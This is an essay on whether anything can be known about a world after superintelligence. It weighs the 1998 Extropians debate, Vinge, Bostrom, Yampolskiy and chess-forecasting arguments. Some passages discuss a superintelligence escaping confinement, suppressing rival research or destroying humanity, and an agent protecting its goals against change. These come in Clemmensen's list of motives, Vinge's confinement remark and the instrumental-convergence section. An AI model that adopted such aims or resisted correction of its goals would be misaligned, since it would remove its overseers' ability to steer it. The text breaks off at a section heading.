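# Whether speculation about a technological singularity beyond human comprehension can be informative

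## The question and the 1998 exchange that posed it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which superhuman minds drive events. People who take the idea seriously usually expect it to bring superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some of them hold that nobody living before the singularity can know anything useful about the world after it, so speculating about that world is just a pastime. Others hold that people can already reason about parts of it and assign better-grounded probabilities to some outcomes than to others.

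The two sides disagree about whether speculation about the world after superintelligence can ever be informative. Speculation here means a claim about what could or will happen that goes beyond tested models and direct data. It is informative when it gives a better-founded probability distribution than ignorance would.

### The exchange of July 1998

The dispute sharpened on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped technology would carry humanity past its biological limits. On 7 July 1998, Bryan Moss wrote that he kept hearing about "the Singularity" and was not sure what it was. Some people seemed to mean a population curve going to infinity, while others meant artificial intelligence speeding up the design of better computers, a mind emerging from the internet, or just a point past which prediction fails. Dan Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, answered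 with his own model, in which a programmer and a set of software tools combine into a first superintelligence that then grows by taking over computers on the network.

A week later Clemmensen made a stronger claim. He said that "radical" believers in the singularity, by which he meant himself and perhaps Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, agreed that the motives and actions of a superintelligence are intrinsically unpredictable. In his opinion, nobody can assign a probability to any physically possible action it might choose. He was therefore very interested in forecasts up to its arrival but had rather little interest in the era after.

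Robin Hanson (1998), then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, replied that the claim, taken literally, seemed clearly false, and asked what Clemmensen meant by it. Leitl sided with Clemmensen. In a passage that Hanson quoted in reply on 16 July, Leitl said he was not even sure that Darwin still applied to such beings, and he could not see how anyone "who goes on two legs" could "sensibly speculate" about them. He said such speculation was entertainment for now. He thought people would need models of the years before superintelligence to adjust course as they approached it, but he objected to forecasting too far ahead too soon.

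Hanson replied that he could not agree or disagree until he knew what a "sensible" speculation was. He offered one possible reading, asking whether Leitl meant that forecasts Hanson might make in 1998 about the year 2098 would be no more accurate, on average, than forecasts one of his ancestors might have made about 2098 in 1898.

This is a low bar, because a forecaster could be badly wrong about 2098 and still clear it if someone with a century's less information would have done worse. Leitl nonetheless answered "Essentially, yes", provided that 2098 falls after the singularity. In that case, he said, a forecaster can safely exclude only what physical law forbids, and known physics does not forbid very much. If growth levelled off first, Hanson's predictions might be accurate.

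Hanson replied on 17 July that a forecaster does not need to exclude anything safely, because a forecast is better whenever it gives the right answer a higher probability. He listed six quantities on which to compare his forecasts with the ancestor's, all concerning the ancestor's descendants in 2098: their number, median mass, age at death, number of immediate descendants each, distance away, and most common religion. He argued that any difference between the two sets of probabilities should count in his favour, "assuming I'm rational", even if his own were more spread out, since the wider spread would reflect that he recognised more possibilities.

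This argument depends heavily on the proviso about rationality. Suppose a judge scores each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability he gave to the outcome that occurs. Write p for Hanson's probabilities and q for the ancestor's. Using his own probabilities, Hanson expects to win by Σ p ln(p/q), a sum over the possible outcomes that is never negative and is zero only if the two forecasters agree. But the ancestor, using his, expects to win by Σ q ln(q/p), so a difference between the forecasts doesn't show which is better. Hanson has the better claim because he knows most of what the ancestor knew and a hundred years more, and additional evidence, if a forecaster uses it rationally, raises the score he should expect. The sceptics doubted that this additional evidence bears on a world run by superintelligence.

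Clemmensen conceded the comparison the same day, calling it "True, but not very helpful." A forecaster in 1898, and he suggested Mark Twain, would have predicted a human future and ignored the alternative, so anyone who allows for the alternative does better. Clemmensen also granted that physics since 1898 lets people rule out more futures. He saw no way to choose among the physically possible ones that remained, which left the forecaster with a uniform distribution, meaning the same probability for each. He added that if the superintelligence happened to be a Mark Twain fan, it might bring about Twain's future, in which case Twain would have been right for the wrong reason.

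Leitl went through Hanson's six quantities on 18 July, mostly questioning the terms in them. He said the number of descendants could be anything from zero to an absurdly large figure, if "number", "human" and "individual" still meant something by then. He answered the question about age at death with "Death? What's that?" He said that molecular circuitry would certainly exist by 2098, then noticed that this was a forecast and told his readers to forget it. He admitted that he was being unconstructive on purpose and privately leaned towards more conservative scenarios, but his point was that no one can be certain. He conceded that Hanson would give the right answer a higher probability than the ancestor would, but added "much good this will do you."

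By 18 July, both sceptics had dropped the version of the claim that Hanson had tested, but they still held that the improvement over 1898 is too general to be useful to anyone. Clemmensen's reason was that there is no rational method for weighing one possible motive of a superintelligence against another. In his final, numbered reply, Hanson denied that human insight drops off suddenly at any date, and Leitl answered that long-range forecasts are a dangerous illusion.

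### Good, Vinge and the black hole

The participants drew on an older idea. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

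In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had presented the essay at a NASA symposium in March 1993 before a magazine printed a slightly changed version. The abstract of the original, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), predicts that humanity will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after. Vinge named four routes to such intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

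The essay's best-known image, an "opaque wall across the future", comes from a passage about science-fiction writers, whose job was to work out what technology might do. Vinge wrote that these writers could once have placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now led to it in the near future. This is weak evidence for a limit on human knowledge. It shows that a group of imaginative people found a task hard, and part of the difficulty may come from fiction's need for characters a reader can follow.

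Vinge also speculated about what would follow the singularity. In the same essay he argued that people could not keep a superhuman mind confined, and that the physical extinction of humanity was one possible result. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order, and asked whether a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering the strong kind. Readers could conclude from the essay either that guessing is hopeless or that some guesses are better than others.

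In a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, Vinge likened the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The 1993 essay does not use this comparison. It cites an earlier use of the word "singularity" by the mathematician John von Neumann, though Vinge thought von Neumann was probably referring to ordinary technical progress.

Popular accounts often speak of an "event horizon" instead of a singularity, but the two are different parts of a black hole. The event horizon is the boundary from behind which no light reaches an outside observer, and general relativity describes it without difficulty. The theory breaks down at the singularity in the middle. In a 1998 reply to his critics, Vinge explained that he had meant the singularity, as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He did not mean that anything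 becomes infinite.

If the trouble is a failed model, somebody may find a better one, but better models do not help an observer who stays outside a horizon. Leitl describes a horizon in his message of 21 July. In his account, a person who passes through the singularity notices nothing unusual except that life gets more hectic, but comes out as a god whom an ordinary human onlooker finds perfectly incomprehensible.

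### The senses of "singularity"

Hanson organized a more formal discussion that autumn. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea because conversations about it tended to wander too widely to test any one claim. Thirteen commented, Vinge responded, and an open discussion ran on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Leitl and Clemmensen were invited, but neither is among the thirteen whom Vinge answered.

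Several contributors thought the word "singularity" was being used for more than one claim. The writer Damien Broderick relayed distinctions drawn by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and prominent transhumanist. Sandberg's "transcension" is humanity's change into something completely different and unknowable. His "inflexion point" is the moment when the S-shaped curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off. His "prediction horizon", or wall, is the date after which people now alive cannot predict or understand much of what happens.

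The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead separated "verticality", a rate of technological change so high that the curve looks vertical, from "superintelligence", the arrival of minds greater than human ones, and both from "unpredictability". It seemed to Bostrom that Vinge believed all three, but he asked whether all three belonged in the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, would there have been no singularity, or would there have been one whose nature Vinge was mistaken about? Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question, but he thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature, since that tended to create a mental block.

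The complaint is fair. Verticality, superintelligence and the inflexion point are claims about the world that a historian could in principle check afterwards, while unpredictability and the prediction horizon are claims about what people know beforehand. Anyone who defines the singularity as unpredictable has assumed the answer to Leitl and Hanson's dispute before looking at any evidence. Rapid change does not by itself imply unpredictability either, since an investor can predict compound growth quite well.

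People still use the word "singularity" inconsistently. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and described the change as part of one exponential curve with no single decisive point. His usage is close to Bostrom's verticality and implies nothing about what anyone can know.

### The strong and the weak claim

In his reply to the symposium, Vinge reduced his idea to two points: superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continues for another few years, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, whereas the thirteen commentators objected most often to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

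Vinge's reply contains two theses, and the rest of the argument depends on distinguishing them. The strong unknowability claim holds that nothing useful can be known now about the world after superintelligence. The weak unknowability claim holds that this world will be harder to understand than past changes were, but that we can still know something about it. Vinge made the weak claim in his second point, calling it the "mild form", and thought it was still very credible.

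Vinge wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, though he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level thought can understand higher levels at least in a general way. Over the previous five or ten years he had also come to see more in a "level-headed" picture of superhumanity. In this picture, the self-aware part of such a being might be no greater than a human intellect, supported by vast unconscious processing, much as human awareness is on a smaller scale. To an observer it would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge liked to speculate about such beings in any case, and he thought such speculation would be a matter of life and death if the transition turned out to be slow.

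In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) said on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied. He found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable" and turned to Vinge's timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but that Vinge was proposing the same change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson and Vinge therefore agreed on the weak claim. Vinge remained sympathetic to the strong claim but gave no argument for it that he himself thought decisive, so the case for it has to come from elsewhere.

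### Four things a person may lack

Part of the difficulty is that "unknowable" covers several kinds of ignorance. A life insurer cannot predict which customers will die this year but knows the probabilities well enough to set workable premiums. People can also predict something reliably without being able to explain it. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works.

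Bostrom also distinguished predicting something from having a sense of what it would be like. His example was a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. Someone might know that it was coming but have no idea how the experiences in it would feel. He thought posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this respect as we are to goldfish, but that people could still usefully predict much of their behaviour.

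A person lacks a probability when he has no defensible reason to give one outcome more weight than another. Clemmensen's uniform distribution describes that condition, and it is the only one of the four that would make speculation uninformative by definition. Leitl's remark that no one can be certain is true, but it concerns predictions, and Hanson never asked for certainty. Vinge's second point concerns explanation. A person could accept both points and still think some forecasts about the world after superintelligence are better than others.

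The four are not fully independent, however, and Leitl's joking answers contain a serious objection. If "death" or "individual" no longer applies to anything in 2098, nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to the median age at death, so a lack of concepts leads to a lack of probabilities. Hanson would have to reply that some quantities will still be meaningful after the change. Among his examples, median physical mass seems more likely to remain meaningful than religious affiliation, although Leitl expressed doubts about mass as well.

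The positions differ most over whether anything known today makes some physically possible futures more likely than others. The aims that a very capable mind is likely to pursue might do so, as might the limits that physics and rivals would set on it. The positions also differ over whether people could follow a superior mind's concepts if somebody explained them patiently, or whether some concepts are permanently beyond us. Leitl and Clemmensen retreated to the claim that a forecast may be better than an ancestor's and still not help anyone decide what to do, or may even do harm by inspiring false confidence. Part of the dispute can be tested against past speculation about distant futures, because many of the predicted dates have passed. Good, for example, thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

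## The case that nothing useful can be said

An argument for the strong unknowability claim must show that a forecaster has no defensible reason to think one outcome more likely than another. Showing that he cannot be certain, or that he would not understand what he saw, is not enough. Writers on the singularity and on the philosophy of history have offered several arguments that might meet this standard, but most establish something weaker. Clemmensen's is the hardest to dismiss.

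### The goldfish

Vinge expected progress after the singularity to leave humans unable to understand the world, and he liked to illustrate this by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. Max More quotes the comparison in full in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If someone brought Twain to 1997 in a time machine, a day or two would be enough to explain to him how the world works, but a goldfish given the same explanations would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge used the analogy again in a 2008 interview with David Orban, in a separate tribute also titled *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, and said he was more firmly on the side of the event horizon than most people.

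Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Some minds cannot understand what a more capable mind is doing, however patiently anyone explains it. Goldfish cannot understand humans.
2. Humans will stand to posthumans as goldfish stand to humans.
3. Therefore humans cannot understand the world after the singularity.

Twain would lack only information, which a few days of teaching could supply, but the goldfish lacks the mental capacity to understand. People who answer Vinge by saying that humanity has coped with great changes before are describing Twain's case. But the story contains no evidence that humans will be in the goldfish's position. If what the goldfish lacks is abstract thought, posthumans might be far above us and still be able to explain themselves to us. Hanson argued along those lines, and Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer.

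Even if the analogy holds, it shows only that people could not understand a singularity, and prediction does not always require understanding. Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians list, thought that even ants can predict some of what humans do.

In a 1997 interview that More reproduces, Vinge himself guessed that posthumans would still have emotions, though more complicated ones. He also expected their early art to feel new to them, because Homer and Shakespeare could not have already made art that requires more than human ability. The guess about art follows from the meaning of "superhuman" and the fact that humans have made all art so far, so it requires no insight into a posthuman mind.

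### Predicting a smarter mind

Another argument for unpredictability starts from the definition of superintelligence. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, argues that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself, which you are not. The entry adds that this does not rule out all predictions.

Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the idea into a proof. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take towards its objectives, even if we know its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

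1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. Therefore no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The contradiction arises only if "accurately" means that the person gets every decision right, or nearly every one. His guesses can fall short of that without being worthless. Suppose the system chooses among ten possible actions at each step, and an observer gives, on average, a 40% probability to the one it takes. He could not reproduce the system's decisions, and he is far less intelligent than it is, but 40% is four times the probability he would give that action if he treated all ten as equally likely. Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-random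 statistical analysis, though it limits how well such analysis can do. He also writes that people may learn to predict a system's overall outcome without being able to predict every step towards it.

The inference that anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions must be equally smart also holds only if the observer has no help and the extra intelligence makes a difference to the decision. If a superintelligence truthfully announced its plans, anyone who could follow the announcement could predict what it would do next. And when a chess program is in check and has one legal move, anyone who knows the rules can predict that move, however much better the program is at chess.

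Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the amount a new observation changes an observer's beliefs. The usual formula is Σ P(M|D) log [P(M|D)/P(M)], where M ranges over the observer's hypotheses and D is the observation. As a rule of thumb, he expects surprise to be proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the mind being observed. By that rule, a mind slightly smarter than its observer would be only slightly surprising, and prediction would not stop at any particular level of intelligence.

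Yampolskiy also draws on computer science. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that people cannot find out what some complex programs will do without running them. Both leave room for partial knowledge. Programmers can often prove something about a particular program, and Yampolskiy quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that a coarser model can reproduce the large-scale behaviour of an irreducible system while ignoring the small-scale details.

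Leitl had made a similar appeal to mathematics in 1998, when he told Hanson that ergodic systems are intrinsically unpredictable and that nobody can prove a superintelligence is not occasionally ergodic. In physics, a system is ergodic if its average behaviour over a long time matches the average over all the states it can reach. Physicists rely on that property to calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, which makes it a poor example for a sceptic.

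### Knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper was not writing about machines. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social science can discover the laws of history and use them to foretell its course. He had Marxism chiefly in mind. A blog essay, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the book's preface, where Popper claimed to have refuted this belief "for strictly logical reasons". His argument is:

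1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The philosopher Richard McDonough argues that future knowledge should be unpredictable, roughly because a person who predicted it would have to know it before he came to know it. Anyone who could have stated in 1900 what physicists would discover by 1915 would already have made those discoveries. A defender of the strong unknowability claim can easily extend the argument, since a superintelligence would presumably discover more than we do, and faster, and its discoveries would shape everything that followed.

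McDonough's reason applies to the content of a discovery, but people can often predict that they will make a discovery without knowing its content. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project expected biologists to have the human DNA sequence within about fifteen years, and it was largely complete by 2003. The planners could not have written out the sequence in advance, but they could foresee some of its uses, such as finding the genes behind inherited diseases.

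Popper also left room for forecasts, allowing in the same book that a natural or social law may let people exclude certain events, though it cannot narrow the possible outcomes to one. A forecaster can therefore assign probabilities to the remaining outcomes without attempting anything Popper declared impossible. A columnist in Mises Wire mentions the defence that Marx only described tendencies, in which case Popper's argument would not apply to him. For the same reason, it does not apply to a claim about what a superintelligence would probably do. McDonough thinks the argument does refute some versions of "scientific" historicism. Richard Hudelson, whose criticism appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, argued in 1980 that Popper had not even shown that laws of social development are unknowable.

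Another difficulty is that Popper's argument applies to every date. People make discoveries every year that affect what happens. If this left forecasters with nothing useful to say about the world after superintelligence, it would also leave them with nothing useful to say about next year. Believers in the strong claim think ordinary forecasting works up to some point and then fails, but they cannot use Popper's argument to locate that point.

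Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, later raised the same difficulty for anyone who defines the singularity as a point past which we cannot predict. He wrote on his blog that the stock market and most of the weather are already rolling singularities by that definition, and asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

One of his readers replied that people have good models of both. An investor does not know tomorrow's share price, but does know that shares have tended to rise over the long run and that extreme movements are more common than a bell curve would suggest. The reader thought that people have no such models for what comes after the singularity, so the best guess was to spread probability as evenly as possible across the outcomes, unless people intervened to make one likelier.

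The reader is right about markets, so defenders of the strong claim must maintain that nobody can have even the kind of knowledge about the world after superintelligence that an investor has about markets. The prediction argument, Yampolskiy's proof and Popper's argument don't establish this, because they only rule out various kinds of exact prediction, which investors don't need.

### No literature and no expert

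Clemmensen objected to the probabilities themselves. Hanson had told him that his failure to think of a method proved little, since he probably could not think how to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, and other people can. Clemmensen answered that he could look up that calculation or ask an expert, and then expect to check the result from first principles. He said there was no literature or expert on the motives of superintelligences, and he doubted that he could check the answers if there were. He added that nobody could reliably evaluate books or expert opinion on human motives either.

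His argument can be put like this:

1. Only the laws of physics limit what a superintelligence can do, so its motives settle what it does.
2. A probability for a motive is defensible only if someone can derive it or check it against an established body of knowledge.
3. No such body of knowledge exists for the motives of superintelligences.
4. Therefore nobody can defend any probability for what a superintelligence will do.

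To illustrate the problem, Clemmensen sent Hanson a list of seven possible motives for a superintelligence, each with a matching action. If it wants to become more intelligent quickly, it rebuilds the solar system as a computer. If it wants power over the long term, it sends self-replicating probes in all directions. If it decides that humanity is wonderful as it is, it goes into hiding and suppresses any research that might lead to another superintelligence. If it concludes that superintelligences are a bad thing, it destroys both itself and humanity. The probability of an action A is Σ P(M) P(A|M), summed over the possible motives M. Clemmensen claimed he had no way to assign either the probability of a motive, P(M), or the probability that the action follows from it, P(A|M).

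Clemmensen had less trouble than he admitted with P(A|M), the probability of an action given a motive. The actions he paired with motives make sense. For example, launching probes does seem a better way to gain long-term power than suicide. The harder problem is estimating P(M), the probability that a superintelligence has a given motive. Hanson doubted that intelligence changes a being's primary purposes much, and Clemmensen replied by asking whether human motives are less complex than those of ants. He was largely right in 1998 that the literature was missing. People have since written a good deal about the subject, and Yampolskiy reviews some of it, but nobody has yet been able to test it against a superintelligence.

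Clemmensen's fallback is weaker than his argument. He told Hanson that he and Leitl were left with a uniform distribution over the physically possible futures, but a uniform distribution requires a list of those futures, and he had also said that nobody can list them all. If his seven motives get equal weight, the superintelligence that admires humanity has a probability of one in seven. Splitting the wish for greater intelligence into a wish for speed and a wish for depth lowers that probability to one in eight, although nobody has learned anything about superintelligences. Philosophers have long known about this problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that ignorance calls for equal probabilities. The probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, and there is no neutral way to do that.

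Clemmensen could avoid the problem by declining to give any probabilities. That position is consistent, but it doesn't give people who think they have some evidence a reason to stop using it.

Hanson made much the same complaint in his reply of 20 July 1998. He thought the two sceptics had gone from saying that we know nothing about the subject to saying that we should not inquire, and that they were now demanding textbooks with formulas. He first cited a mathematical paper of his own, which he said derived predictions about behaviour after the singularity from first principles. He then argued that people can express only a tiny fraction of what they know as equations, so a lack of equations does not show a lack of knowledge. Even total ignorance would not prove that people could learn nothing if they tried. Nor is insight tied to a single year, he argued, so an expert on banking already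 knows things that bear on banking after the singularity, even though nobody has written a book with that title. Insight into so broad a subject also grows by small steps. People in 1998 knew more about 2098 than people in 1898 had, and they would probably know more again in ten years, so Hanson saw no point in the future at which their knowledge suddenly dropped to nothing.

Clemmensen answered Hanson point by point the same evening. He enjoyed the paper but said it assumed without support that a superintelligence would want to expand and that there would be more than one. He argued that a superintelligence might accept all of Hanson's reasoning and then conclude from examining itself that every superintelligence would want to merge with the others, and that a single superintelligence would have no use for banks. Humans understand art in a way that differs in kind from how chimpanzees do,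 and he saw no reason to assume that we could follow a superintelligence's art.

He granted that first principles might be too much to ask for, but thought it dangerous to ask for less. He wrote that humanity's vast knowledge and insight had led to "consensus belief systems such as christianity, communism, and freudian psychology". He did not say outright that these were false, but his warning depends on the idea that many intelligent people can build an elaborate system, agree on it and be wrong.

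The warning that grand theories of human affairs usually fail is a good reason to trust one's own theory less and spread one's probabilities more widely. But that adjustment relies on evidence about past speculation, and it doesn't justify treating all outcomes as equally likely. The warning also applies to the strong unknowability claim, which was a sweeping thesis that a few like-minded people shared and could not test.

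Hanson's point about small steps has a gap too. He compared what forecasters at different times knew about the same year. Finding a sudden drop in foresight requires comparing what a single forecaster knows about different years. Knowledge about 2098 could have grown steadily since 1898 and still be tiny compared with what the same people know about the last year before superintelligence arrives.

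His point that insight is not tied to the year is stronger. Our knowledge could drop to nothing at the singularity only if every field that bears on the later world, including physics and computer science, became irrelevant at once. Clemmensen described how banking might become irrelevant, but only by assuming a single superintelligence. If there are many and they trade with each other, a banker's knowledge might still apply, and a forecaster can work through both cases. Clemmensen would also need a similar explanation for every other field.

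### Assumptions that would not survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to supply one argument that would cover nearly all of them. Yudkowsky, then a teenager who wrote about AI and later a prominent voice on its dangers, was among the thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998. He objected to people who ask how the singularity will change our world, because they keep everything familiar and add one imagined change. His argument runs:

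1. People who picture life after the singularity rely on default assumptions taken from the life they know.
2. Those assumptions hold because of evolution, the large-scale laws of physics, and game theory as it applies to mortal beings.
3. None of these would survive superintelligence.
4. Therefore our default assumptions are no guide to life after the singularity.

He argued that a superintelligence could overrule whatever evolution had dictated. He thought everyday physics was hideously wasteful, because a basketball in flight uses septillions of particles to work out one simple curve. In his view, a superintelligence would simulate the ball and use the rest of the matter for other calculations. Game theory normally deals with several agents who have conflicting goals or limited resources, and he asked whether any of those conditions would still hold. When he asked what life would be like,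 his answer was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

This argument is an excellent warning against lazy speculation. Somebody who imagines 2098 with faster computers and the same offices has probably never asked what keeps offices in existence. But the conclusion covers only claims that rest on default assumptions. Other claims might pass Yudkowsky's test, which is that anyone who argues about life after the singularity should be able to program the argument into a "blank-slate AI" that shares none of our assumptions. A derivation from stated premises and fundamental physics could pass. His own reasoning about the basketball assumes that the deeper laws of physics will still hold and that a superintelligence would prefer computation to basketballs.

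His points about game theory were questions, and a forecaster who does not know whether there will be one agent or many can give some probability to each. Yudkowsky also made predictions, writing that we might survive the singularity but that human civilization would not. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, published the same year, Yudkowsky (1998) gave what he called a series of educated guesses about the nature of life after the singularity.

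### Whether "unknowable" is a claim to knowledge

To say that the world after superintelligence is unknowable is a stronger claim than to say that one doesn't know what it will be like. It means that nothing anyone could learn today would make any outcome more or less likely. Bostrom made this point in 1998 when he called unpredictability a very strong claim, because it implies both that we know little about the later world and that we cannot get such knowledge.

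A sceptic can say that a world shaped by superintelligence is unknowable without contradicting himself, because his claim is about the limits of human evidence and not about that world. In the same way, somebody can know that a sealed cardboard box hides its contents without knowing what is inside. But he knows this because he understands cardboard and light. Physicists likewise have good reason to think that nobody can predict when a particular uranium atom will decay, because this limit follows from quantum mechanics, a well-tested theory. The same theory gives the probability of decay in any given period. The strong unknowability claim has no comparable theory behind it. If its defenders had a theory of superintelligence good enough to prove the limit, they would probably also know something useful about superintelligence.

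In practice the sceptics do make assumptions about the singularity. Clemmensen's argument assumes that a superintelligence will act on its motives and that only physics will constrain it. At the end of his list of motives, he asked Hanson, as an extra-credit problem, whether human concepts like motivation and action apply to a superintelligence at all. If they do not, his argument loses its starting point. Vinge also contradicted the strong claim by ranking scenarios. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list in September 1998, he said that he thought some likelier than others, though he usually admitted first that he had no business speculating.

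Bostrom also pointed out that people who accepted the claim would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not predict how their actions now would affect the world after it. This does not show that the claim is false, but it is a problem for Leitl's hope that people could adjust their course as the singularity approaches, because they cannot tell which adjustments are good without some idea of where different courses lead.

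## The case that goals can be predicted even when actions cannot

The arguments for the strong unknowability claim mostly show that nobody can foresee exactly what a superintelligence will do. People who think some forecasts are possible usually accept this, but they point out that an observer who knows what a capable agent wants can often predict the outcome, even if he couldn't have predicted any of the steps.

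### Chess and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky developed this idea in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, ten years after he had answered "Mu" to questions about life after the singularity. He wrote that he couldn't predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves. He could only guess the best move he saw himself, and he would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. But because he believed Kasparov was the better player, he expected the game to end in one of the many positions that count as wins for Kasparov. A draw or a loss would count against that belief, so it is a real prediction.

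In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he is sure enough of the destination to get into the car. To be that sure, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the roads. He doesn't need to know the roads himself, or even where the drive starts.

Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. An observer considering a sufficiently intelligent agent becomes less confident about its exact actions but more confident about their final outcome. The name refers to Vinge, who was once told by the editor John Campbell that he couldn't write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and neither could anyone else.

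Chess players can put numbers on the confidence. The Elo system rates players from their past results and predicts the stronger player's average score as

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the lead in rating points, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Since draws count for half, a player who averages 0.99 wins at least 98% of the games. A spectator who has never learned how a knight moves can make this forecast from the two ratings. If somebody asked him for the next move instead, and there were twenty legal ones, he could only give each of them 5%.

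Someone can know little about each move and still know a lot about the result. Arbital illustrates this with RandomBlue, an imaginary variation on Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Before each move, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks one at random using those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is identical for the two programs, but you should expect to do far better against RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one picked by chance. You know that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, but your probabilities for individual moves don't capture that knowledge.

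Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict every decision of a superintelligence is therefore compatible with good forecasts of what those decisions will bring about.

### What chess supplies

Forecasting is easier in the chess example than it would be for a superintelligence. The forecaster knows from the rules what both players want, and from their ratings how well each has pursued that aim against similar opponents. A superintelligence has no rating, and its goal is what is in dispute.

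The more able an agent is, the more a forecast of what it will achieve depends on getting its goal right. Suppose a favourite leads by 800 rating points, but a gambler may have bribed him to lose, which a player that strong can certainly do. A spectator who puts the probability of a bribe at b should expect the favourite to score 0.99 × (1 − b). If b is one in ten, that is 0.89. If b is one half, it is about 0.5, the score he would expect from two equal players, so the ratings don't help him predict the result. A spectator who confidently ruled out a bribe that had in fact taken place would almost certainly be wrong, and would have forecast better without seeing the ratings.

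The forecast also depends on the gap in skill between the players, not their absolute skill. If two players far above the spectator's level have equal ratings, each has an expected score of 0.5. Several superintelligences with conflicting aims would leave us in a similar position, at least when predicting which of them would get its way.

### Reading the goal from the makers

Bostrom proposed one way to learn the goal in his contribution to the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea. He called it the track hypothesis, and it runs roughly like this:

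1. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what they value.
2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will let it make the world conform to those values.
4. Therefore the world will settle into a state that contains as much as possible of whatever the dominant agents value.

Bostrom called each such end state an attractor, and the course of events leading to it a track. The forecaster must then list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when somebody creates the first superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer to Clemmensen, who saw no way to assign a probability to a superintelligence's motive, because we have plenty of evidence about human motives, even if Clemmensen distrusted most of what people had written on the subject.

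Bostrom allowed that the creators of a superintelligence might make a serious mistake and give it values they never intended. He could imagine one whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it. This gives too little weight to accidents, because people could build such a mind without meaning to. He also conceded that a forecaster might know the dominant value and still not know what the world would look like, since it may be very hard to work out which physical structure contains the most pleasure. Many people also don't hold their values in a form that anyone could maximize. For example, someone who loves his garden does not usually want as much garden as possible.

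The usual argument for the second premise is that an agent that gives up a goal makes that goal less likely to be achieved, so a rational agent will protect its goals. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby neglect the means to any goal it has, because once it abandons the goal, it no longer has it.

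If they are right, dropping a goal need not be irrational, but a forecaster wants to know whether the agent would do it. An agent that always picks the act it expects to produce the most paperclips will keep its goal if given the choice, because it makes that choice while it still wants paperclips. But somebody might build an agent that doesn't treat its own goals as something to choose in this way, and its goals could drift. People often change their aims without feeling that they have made an error.

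### A forecast about goals that its author withdrew

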